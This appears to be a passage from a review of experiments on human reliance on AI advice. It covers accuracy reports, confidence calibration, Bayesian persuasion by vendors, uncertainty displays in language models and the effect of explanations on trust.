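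The recovery is harder to interpret, because it was justified only if participants had reason to believe the shortcomings mattered less than they had thought. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people trusted and relied on an algorithm more when its errors were presented as chances for it to learn. Presenting errors this way gives people useful information about future performance if the algorithm does learn from them, but otherwise it is only persuasion.

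### An algorithm worth using half the time

To test whether people rely on an algorithm when it will help them, researchers need a task in which it helps only some of the time. Liang, Donkin and Newell (2021) used such a task in *Is it auto or manual?*. Participants watch a cloud of moving dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and say which way they drift. People are right about 95% of the time when enough dots drift together, but do little better than guessing when very few do. An algorithm offers advice that participants know is right 70% of the time, so they should ignore it on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

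The same researchers and a fourth colleague reported a fuller series of experiments in 2022, with psychology students in Sydney who could earn up to five Australian dollars for accuracy. In the simplest version, the advice appeared automatically on some of the displays. One group of 32 students judged dots, and another group of 55 judged whether mammograms showed cancer. On easy images, both groups were right about 90% of the time and the advice made almost no difference, even though 30% of it was wrong. On hard images, it raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for dots and 13 for mammograms. But even with advice, the students got only about 60% of the hard images right, when they could have got 70% by always following it.

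In the next experiment, 162 students saw the algorithm's advice only if they asked for it and waited one second. They asked on 30% to 40% of hard displays, depending on their training, and on 8% of easy ones. On hard displays they were right 67% of the time with advice and 59% without. On easy displays they were right 83% of the time with advice and 95% without, though they probably asked about the ones they found least clear. Half the displays were easy and half were hard, so a student working alone would have got about 74% right, and one who used the algorithm on every hard display and no easy one would have got about 83%. The students averaged 78%, so they achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

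Some of these students had practised on hard displays before the algorithm became available. The practice did not make them better at judging the dots, but they asked for advice on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for students who had practised only on easy ones. They asked no more often on easy displays, so they had apparently learned how bad they were at the hard ones.

Feedback during the main task was less useful. The researchers showed half the students their own scores after each block of 80 displays, but this made no overall difference to how often they asked for advice. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw their scores asked for advice less often (on 15% of all displays, compared with 24% for those who did not). The researchers tentatively suggest that these students used the scores to track their own improvement rather than to compare themselves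 with the algorithm.

In a further experiment, 65 students practised on hard displays and saw both their own score and the algorithm's after each block. About half also read a hint that nobody in the previous experiment had scored above 65% on hard displays, and that they could reach 70% by using the algorithm for those. Students who read the hint asked for advice on 56% of hard displays, and the others on 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students scored 65% with the hint and 63% without it. The hint did seem to help them score above 65% in more of the six blocks, 4.2 on average compared with 3.3.

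The students may have had good reasons to rely on the algorithm as little as they did. In the experiment with 162 students, asking for advice on all 240 hard displays would have meant four minutes of waiting and earned a student about 45 cents more than never asking. In the experiment with the hint, students received the full bonus if they did well on the easy displays and scored above 65% on the hard ones in two of the six blocks. Fifty of the 65 students managed this, so they had little reason to keep asking. Some students also told the researchers that they wanted to beat the algorithm.

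Scores on the dot task could nevertheless distinguish between two students who both rate their trust in the algorithm at 7 out of 10, when one uses it only on hard displays and the other uses it at random. A student who refused all advice would be close to guessing on hard displays, and one who always followed it would get 30% of the easy displays wrong. A student has to rely on the algorithm selectively to do well on both.

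Students in this series could see whether a display was hard, but a doctor cannot always tell whether a scan is hard to read. The algorithm was also equally accurate throughout, so the students were adjusting to their own need for help, not to changes in its performance. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of performance in 2021 by comparing algorithms that were right 70% and 80% of the time. Participants with the better algorithm did rely on it more, but they asked for the extra advice on easy displays, where they were right about 95% of the time and did not need it.

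People may ask for advice on easy displays because they already know the answer and can check whether the algorithm is as good as the researchers claim. The 2022 series suggests that some students did this. Among 73 students who asked about easy displays early on, those who saw the algorithm make more mistakes did not clearly avoid it on hard displays later. By contrast, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people tend to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it err, even when it outperforms them. The students in the 2022 series knew from the start that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time, so a mistake gave them no reason to think worse of it.

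### Stated and observed accuracy

Most people who use an algorithm have to weigh the accuracy its makers state against the accuracy they see themselves. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how people combine the two in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked online workers in the US to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of forty dates, workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Halfway through, they saw their own score and the model's.

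In the largest experiment, with 1,994 workers, some read nothing about the model's accuracy and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. All four figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that achieved those scores on a separate set of dates but made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment. Workers who read 90% or 95% generally followed those predictions more often than workers who read a lower figure or none. Halfway through, everyone saw a report that the model had got 80% of the first twenty dates right, and the stated figure then had a smaller effect. It accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer before the report and about 1% afterwards. Paying some workers ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

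Workers agreed with the model more often after the halfway report, whatever accuracy figure they had first read. This included those who had read 95% and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that workers compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had matched the model, so nearly all of them were right to rely on it more, even when it had done worse than advertised.

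Another experiment, with 757 workers, used stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. Some workers saw a model get 55% of the first twenty dates right, and the stated figure then had no detectable effect on them. Others saw a model get all twenty right, and the stated figure still influenced them. They seem to have given it too much weight. A model that is right 60% of the time would get twenty in a row about once in 27,000 attempts, so workers who had read 60% had strong evidence that the figure did not apply to these dates. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of twenty almost as rarely, and workers who saw that score did appear to discard the figure. But the two groups judged different dates, and in a later experiment with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the figure influenced even workers who had seen the model score 55%.

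That later experiment, with 1,042 workers, comes close to the causal test of warranted trust. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty dates right, and every worker then saw the same predictions for the other twenty. Workers relied on the model more if it had done better on the first twenty, regardless of the stated accuracy they had read.

Yin and colleagues counted how often workers followed the model without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so their results don't show whether workers relied on it well. Twenty dates are also a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time has an almost 9% chance of scoring 65% or worse on twenty cases, and people who see such a run may distrust a good model. Telling them its overall accuracy may not help much, since such figures did not improve people's decisions in a 2026 experiment described in the next section.

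### How true information can persuade

Yin and colleagues changed how often people followed identical advice by telling them different facts about it. Economists would call this persuasion, which Kamenica (2019) defines as influencing behaviour by providing information. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it includes information that helps people decide. But the economic theory also explains how honest information can raise reliance while helping only the person who supplies it.

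The theory starts from a constraint on rational belief. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a diagnostic system deserves to be relied on, and is about to read the results of a trial. If she expected the results to raise her estimate to 40% on average, she should raise it to 40% now. Before she reads them, therefore, the possible rises and falls in her trust must balance:

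Pr(good result) × trust after a good result + Pr(bad result) × trust after a bad result = trust now

Information can therefore raise a rational person's trust, but she cannot expect beforehand that it will. If a researcher gives every participant a favourable report about an algorithm and their trust rises, the researcher cannot tell whether they are rational or credulous. Rational participants would have trusted the algorithm less after an unfavourable report, while credulous ones might have been impressed by any report, so the researcher has to give some participants bad news to tell the two apart. Rises and falls in trust have to balance only in the person's own expectations, however. If people start out too pessimistic about algorithms, accurate reports will, and should, raise their trust on average.

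*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much one person can still influence another's decisions under this constraint. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants and must report whatever he finds. The judge is perfectly rational and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor wants convictions, yet she convicts 60% of defendants.

Suppose 30 of every 100 AI systems a vendor sells deserve reliance. Users know this but cannot tell which ones are good. They will rely on a system if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without a test, they rely on none, and with a test that only the 30 good systems pass, they rely on those 30. The vendor does better with an easier test that all 30 good systems and 30 of the 70 bad ones pass. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for users to rely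 on all 60.

| Test | Good systems relied on | Bad systems relied on | Correct decisions by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Only good systems pass | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| All good systems and three in seven bad ones pass | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Users now rely on 60 systems instead of none, but they make no more correct decisions than they did without a test, because 30 of those systems are good and 30 are bad. The vendor has not lied, and users correctly believe that a system that passes has an even chance of being good. Their trust is calibrated, but it has poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, because they trust the good and bad systems in this group equally.

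The vendor gains because users' behaviour changes only at a threshold. A user who thinks a system has a 30% chance of being good will not rely on it, so the vendor loses nothing if a failed test lowers that chance to zero, and gains a user if the system passes. If users relied on systems in exact proportion to their trust, the gains from good news and the losses from bad news would cancel out. If users already rely on every system by default, the vendor does best to publish nothing, because a test result could only reduce their reliance.

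More cautious users force the vendor to set a stricter test. If a share *p* of systems is good and users require a probability of at least *t* that a system is good, where *t* is higher than *p*, the vendor can get them to rely on at most *p*/*t* of all systems. For example, if 30% of systems are good and users require 90%, they will rely on at most a third of systems, and the vendor's test can pass only one in 21 bad systems. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad, but Robertson shows that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he does not underestimate her aversion. Similarly, if a vendor designs the test for users who require 50% but they actually require 60%, none of them will rely on the systems that pass.

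In the model, the vendor must publish every result and users know how hard the test is, but real users are often worse off. If they mistake the easy test for the strict one, they will be certain that all 60 passing systems are good. If vendors can run the easy test three times and publish only a pass, about 57 of the 70 bad systems will pass at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. A system with a published pass would then have a 35% chance of being good, little better than the 30% users started with. To judge a published result, users need to know how often a bad system would achieve it and how many results the vendor left out.

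### Is it a mistake to prefer the human?

Some people will still prefer a human even when they are given honest and informative results. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish preferring people even though algorithms generally outperform them from a "softer" aversion, in which people lack clear evidence about which is better. The softer form may just be caution. Caution is a weaker excuse for participants in *Trusting algorithms*, because many of them had read about the algorithm's relative performance and said this made them trust it more.

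The case that people who rejected the algorithm were biased rests on a long record of algorithms outperforming human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed 20 studies that compared human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. People who reject the better forecaster make more mistakes.

Experiments also show people rejecting good advice with little reason to. In 1986, Arkes and colleagues asked participants to judge from three grades whether students had made the honours list, and gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. They warned some participants that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway, and scored lower than if they had followed it. In 1999, Ridderikhoff and van Herk gave doctors a program that produced the correct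 diagnosis in 96% of cases, using information the doctors had entered themselves. The doctors rarely changed their conclusions, even when the correct diagnosis was at the top of its list. Participants in both experiments had the final say whether or not they took the advice, so a wish to stay in control does not explain why they ignored it, and overconfidence is a more likely explanation.

Some stickiness may be habit. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer let people delegate choices between lotteries to an algorithm. Most were happy from the start to delegate to one that maximised the expected payoff, and people tended to stick with whatever they had chosen, whether delegating or deciding for themselves. Habit is bad for calibration even when it favours the algorithm, because someone who delegates out of habit may not notice if the algorithm gets worse.

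But there are good reasons to prefer a human. We can ask a person to explain a decision, hear an appeal and take the blame. Professionals also have to consider their reputations. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow found in 2007 that patients thought less of doctors who used a computer to help with a diagnosis. A doctor who avoids such a program may therefore be responding sensibly to her patients' prejudice, although the patients may be worse off as a result.

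But people's stated preferences for human decisions partly reflect beliefs about the quality of those decisions. *On preferring people to algorithms* surveyed people in several countries and found that a strong majority preferred human decision-makers. A brief account of the data an algorithm used cut that majority by 11 percentage points, and good experiences with algorithms reversed the preference. If people valued human decisions entirely for their own sake, their preferences would not have changed so easily.

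In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) measured how people trade control against results. They asked 211 people in the UK to imagine investing a tenth of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each offered an expected return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, too close to the midpoint of 4 to show a preference for either. The average rose from 2.57 to 4.97 when the algorithm offered the higher return, but only from 3.49 to 3.99 when it left the participant in control.

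When Schaap and Bosse repeated the experiment with a real pound to invest, the return mattered as much as before and control made no detectable difference. People may care less about control than they say they do, or a pound may be too little for them to care about controlling, so the result may not apply to their savings.

In dating, control mattered more than accuracy. Another 210 participants chose between an algorithm and a human matchmaker. Each was 75% or 95% accurate, and each either let the participant decide whether to accept the match or decided for her. Raising the algorithm's accuracy increased the average preference for it from 2.89 to 4.19, while giving participants control over its choice increased it from 2.66 to 4.36. Some of this desire for control may be a concern for results, because a person knows things about her own taste that no matchmaker does, and a veto lets her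 use that knowledge to get a better match.

Whether refusing to switch is a mistake therefore depends on what the person would give up for control and on who bears the consequences. Someone who turns down a more accurate matchmaker because she values choosing for herself lowers only her own chances of a good match. A doctor who ignores a better diagnosis because she likes to rely on her own judgement puts her patient at risk. Preferring to drive oneself falls somewhere in between, since it affects both the driver and other people on the road.

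Schaap and Bosse's dating experiment also gives some idea of how much of the preference is about control rather than machines. The average preference was 5.55, well towards the algorithm, when only the algorithm left the decision to the participant, and 2.22 when only the human did. When both offered the same degree of control, it was about 3.1, so a modest preference for the human remained.

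## Warnings, confidence scores and records on similar cases

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Researchers have tried several kinds of information that might do better, including descriptions of a system's weaknesses given in advance and information shown with each answer, such as a confidence score or the system's record on similar cases.

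### A warning that raised trust

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a warning on 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 close-up images of skin lesions. With each image, an AI gave a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, another for how closely the image resembled its training images, and a map of the areas that influenced the AI most. Participants rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy on the same scale.

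They had each read one of five introductions. One group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. Three groups saw two predictions: two high-confidence, two low-confidence, or one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

People who received this warning trusted the predictions more, with an average rating of about 73, compared with 67 for people who had seen no examples. The gap was still almost six points after the researchers adjusted for differences such as how trusting people were beforehand. Estimates of accuracy were also higher, by a similar amount. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

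The warning itself may have had little effect. People who saw the same kinds of example without it gave ratings only about two points lower, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The statistically significant difference was between people who saw both examples and a warning and people who saw neither. Perhaps a developer who demonstrates a weakness seems more honest, or people trust a system more when they have been told more about it.

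A rise of six points improves calibration only if people trusted the system too little before. Ventura and colleagues measured the distance between people's ratings and six indicators of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. These distances differed significantly between the warned group and the group without examples on three of the six indicators for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The main article does not report which group's ratings were closer to the AI's actual performance, so it is hard to say whether the warning made people better judges of the AI. None of the other introductions had a reliable effect on trust ratings.

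The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the AI did better on some sets than on others, so some of the 31% would appear even if everyone gave every prediction a 70. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained only 6% of the variation and the introduction added 5%.

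Practice didn't visibly help either. Trust fell by about a fifth of a point per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the researchers took the introductions into account. They tried to model how calibration changed over the 15 cases but could not get reliable estimates. Participants had little chance to learn because nobody told them which lesions were melanoma.

Participants also didn't have to make a medical decision, such as whether to see a doctor about a lesion. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were so closely correlated (0.87 or higher) that many people probably gave much the same answer three times. The warning would have been hard to act on anyway, because knowing that a blurred photograph can cause a wrong prediction is useful when taking a photograph but doesn't help people identify which of 15 finished predictions is wrong.

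### The record on similar cases

The loan officer described earlier did best when she knew that the AI was usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the self-employed. A system could show her that record beside each application. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends this approach for doctors. It draws on an experiment with 272 people in which showing the AI's record on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. The article adds that the record was especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong.

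*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) is the original report of the experiment, in which Americans recruited online guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education, occupation and working hours. They did ten practice cases and then forty for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the forty.

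One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's prediction. Each of the other three groups saw the prediction and one more piece of information: the AI's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. The researchers produced the last figure by training a second, simpler model to group people by where the AI tended to make mistakes. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar people.

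People working alone got 78.0% of cases right. Those who saw only the prediction got 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy got 79.6%, but neither improvement was significant. The group with the record scored 81.5% and the group with confidence scores 82.5%. Both did significantly better than people working alone and slightly better than the AI's 80%, a small degree of complementary performance. Compared with working alone, though, the gain was less than two extra correct answers out of forty. The group with the record scored 2.5 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the prediction, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

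The signals' effect on reliance is clearer. Behzad and colleagues calculated how each group's extra information changed the odds of following the AI, compared with people who saw only the prediction. They had paired four of the AI's eight mistakes with a low confidence score and a poor record on similar people, and the other four with a high score and a good record.

| AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Confidence score | Record on similar people |
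|---|---|---|---|
| Right | × 1.32 | × 2.06 | × 2.23 |
| Wrong, with a low score or poor record | × 1.38 | × 0.61 | × 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high score or good record | × 1.31 | × 2.79 | × 1.88 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed its answer by about a third, whether the answer was right or wrong. This matches the pattern of the reassuring feature in the earlier arithmetic, although the estimates for wrong answers are too uncertain to confirm an increase. Showing the AI's record on similar cases or its confidence score made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong answers that came with a low figure. Both also made people more likely to follow wrong answers that came with a high figure. Someone who would otherwise have followed 80% of those wrong answers would follow about 88% after seeing the record and about 92% after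 seeing the confidence score.

The record did harm when the AI was confident and wrong, so these results don't support the claim that it was especially valuable in those cases. It may have done less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not significant. The record also couldn't have done better in this design, because the researchers chose cases in which the two signals agreed, so the record was misleadingly good whenever the AI was confident and wrong.

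A record could still be more useful than a confidence score, because it comes from checking past answers against the truth, while the score comes from inside the model (here, from the votes of many small decision trees). If a lending model were 90% confident about self-employed applicants but right about only 30% of them, users could see the problem from the record but not from the score. To find out whether users benefit, researchers would need to include cases where the record and the score differ, and decide which past cases count as similar. Behzad and colleagues' second model, which made that judgement, was right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had made a mistake.

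### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

A model's confidence is calibrated if its answers are right as often as the confidence scores imply. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be right, and of those it gives with 60% confidence, six in ten. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's *N* answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

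ECE = Σ (number of answers in group / *N*) × |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

Calibration doesn't guarantee that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of that is the AUC, or area under the curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three systems give the same 100 answers, 75 of them right, but attach different scores:

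| Confidence shown | Right answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 75% on all 100 | 75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 98% on the first 50, 80% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The system that shows 75% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is only its overall accuracy, repeated a hundred times. The one that shows 98% and 80% is overconfident, but it separates right from wrong answers as well as the calibrated system above it. A user who knew how overconfident it was could correct its scores and find them just as useful as the calibrated system's.

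People seem to be bad at making that correction. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

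| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

Only about a quarter of the participants whose AI was overconfident or underconfident recognised this. Most thought its confidence was about right, and all three groups reported similar levels of trust. Participants had little way to detect the problem, because they could check the AI only against their own knowledge of cities.

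Li and colleagues then told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on their practice answers. The first group had received neither. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People followed fewer wrong answers from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and overall they gained no more from its advice than the first group had.

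Average trust in the underconfident AI's predictions was lower than in the first experiment, 4.42 compared with 4.99. Yet an AI that is right 70% of the time while showing 60% confidence on average is more accurate than its scores suggest, so people who learn this should be readier to follow its answers. Noticing mistakes through feedback does not fully explain the lower trust, because people with the well-calibrated AI also received feedback and trusted it about as much as before. People apparently took the news that the scores were wrong as a reason to doubt the answers.

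### Following the label

A well-calibrated confidence score can also mislead in a particular case, because predictions made with 90% confidence will still be wrong about one time in ten. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of what happens in those cases, although they describe their results differently.

Researchers asked 184 people to solve twenty logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a supposed AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. They called it calibrated when right advice had high confidence or wrong advice had low confidence, as it did on eight puzzles. On seven puzzles, right advice had low confidence or wrong advice had high confidence. On the remaining five, the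 advice had medium confidence.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated advice. Participants who started with a wrong answer were more likely to accept the AI's correction than to keep their answer when the AI showed high confidence, but far more likely to keep their answer when it showed low confidence. Participants also gave up right answers for wrong ones more often when the AI showed high confidence.

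Fregosi and colleagues applied the word "calibrated" to single answers, judged by whether they turned out to be right. In the usual sense, a model that is right about nine in ten of its high-confidence answers is calibrated, but by their rule the tenth answer is not. Because every participant saw the same 20 puzzles, nobody used a well-calibrated system throughout. Among the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label matched whether the answer was right in eight, barely more often than chance.

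The experiment mainly shows that people follow confident advice and disregard hesitant advice. This helps when confidence goes with being right, but people would do much the same if the labels were worthless. Participants did rate the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted the answer (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a scale of 1 to 4), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a hint that people sensed the difference. The gap between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was much larger (2.48 compared with 1.87).

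Disregarding low-confidence advice was not obviously wise either. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of such puzzles, only a little better than guessing. Someone with that success rate should accept even a low-confidence answer if it has more than about a one in four chance of being right. The labels didn't give a percentage for "low", so participants could not have worked out when to prefer their own answer.

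### When the wording hides the model's confidence

Language models usually give people text without a confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o each assigned to their own answers. Participants in the US then read the answers with the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

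The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The estimates of people who read the explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the models' true accuracy than the models' own probabilities were. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

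The choice of questions may have contributed to that overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%. People used to asking a chatbot easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But wrong expectations about overall accuracy don't explain why people were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

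In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave people explanations that were long or short and opened with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or gave them no explanation. People's confidence rose and fell with these phrases, as it should. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

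The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when its confidence is low. Both gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that people can use such wording, though no participant used such a model throughout the experiment.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgements but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, which they gave after reading the model's. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right and the model got 52%. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could often tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

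### Marking uncertainty on the screen

Some designers show uncertainty visually. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 100 people compared two models using a display called Unsupervised DeepView. Their trust was significantly lower, by about half a standard deviation, for the model that the researchers had designed to be more uncertain. This result passes a simple version of the causal test, because trust fell when the model was worse on the displayed quality. But the participants were rating whole models, and a person can rank two models correctly without knowing which of their predictions to reject.

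Highlighting the uncertain words in a chatbot's answer is more specific, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier work in which it reduced over-reliance when people searched for information. However, the paper also points out that the highlighting reflects uncertainty about words, not about meaning. A model may give "film" and "movie" similar probabilities while giving the director's name a high one. It may also give a high probability to every word of a false statement. A user who assumes the highlighted words are the likely errors will check the wrong things. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that how finely an interface marks uncertainty affects both how much people rely on a language model and how they verify its answers.

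The other extreme is a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. It takes almost no effort to add, and one classroom study found that it made students less likely to follow wrong answers. But the notice looks the same beside right and wrong answers, so any doubt it causes will tend to apply to both unless users have another way to tell them apart.

### When a signal can improve a decision

A signal that varies with the AI's accuracy helps only if it would change what a sensible user does. The calibrated system in the table above is 90% confident in half its answers and 60% confident in the rest. If a user is right 70% of the time on every case, she should follow the confident answers and use her own judgement on the others. She can then expect 45 + 35 = 80 right answers out of 100, compared with 75 if she always followed the AI and 70 if she never did. The scores don't help her if she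 is right only 50% of the time, because she should then follow every answer, or if she is right 95% of the time, because she should then ignore the AI. For someone choosing between her own answer and the AI's, the signal is useful only if her own accuracy lies between the lowest and highest figures it shows.

This may explain why case-by-case signals improved decisions about incomes but not answers to exam questions. Behzad and colleagues' participants were nearly as accurate as the AI, so their own judgment was often a reasonable alternative when its confidence was low. People without specialist training score about 35% on questions like those Steyvers and colleagues used, so they should prefer their own answer only when the AI's is very doubtful.

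Confidence scores can help even a user who knows nothing about the subject, if she can look answers up. Suppose she has time to check half of the 100 answers and always finds the truth. If she picks them at random, she can expect 87.5 right answers in total. If she checks the 50 with the lower confidence, she can expect 95. Steyvers and colleagues told the participants who judged answers to trivia questions not to look anything up. That made sense for measuring their judgement, but it stopped them from checking doubtful answers, which is the most useful thing a person can do with them.

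The overconfident system, with its scores of 98% and 80%, would work just as well for her for this purpose, since she only needs to know which answers are more doubtful. It would not work for the user who is right 70% of the time. If that user believed the scores, she would follow the AI on every case and get 75 right instead of 80. The system that shows 75% for everything is perfectly calibrated but would help neither user.

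## Explanations that accompany AI advice

An AI system can give reasons with its advice, such as highlighted words in a document, a chart of the facts that counted most, or a few sentences of argument. Designers hope that people will read the reasons and reject the advice when the reasons are bad. But almost any reason may make advice more convincing, whether or not the advice is right. The same explanation could have both effects if a person catches the crude mistakes but accepts the subtle ones. To improve calibration, explanations have to widen the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

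### An AI no better than its users

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was always much better at the task than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The improvement may therefore have come from people following the AI more often, not from spotting its mistakes.

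In experiments first posted online in 2020, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that nobody could do well just by following the AI. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, and people working alone in pilot studies had scored within three percentage points of it. Workers who judged reviews could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%.

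Across all the tasks, 1,626 people took part. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For LSAT questions, it was a sentence or two of argument. The researchers condensed this argument from a preparation book when the AI was right and wrote it themselves when the AI was wrong.

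On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any task. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

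The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved people's performance by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

The explanations may have added little because people could already see the AI's confidence scores. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 answers it was less confident about. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this by showing the case for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. This is unsurprising, because 18 of the 25 less confident answers were right, and rejecting right and wrong answers alike more often would have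 lowered people's scores.

### More persuasive wording

Language models can argue for a prediction in whatever style a designer wants. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used this ability to test whether more persuasive explanations mislead people more. Half of their 320 online participants guessed whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half guessed whether a student had passed a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about three quarters of the time for incomes and two thirds for students.

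In each half, a quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but reliance did. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would keep rising with persuasiveness, but it tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. People who read that version also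 took much longer to decide.

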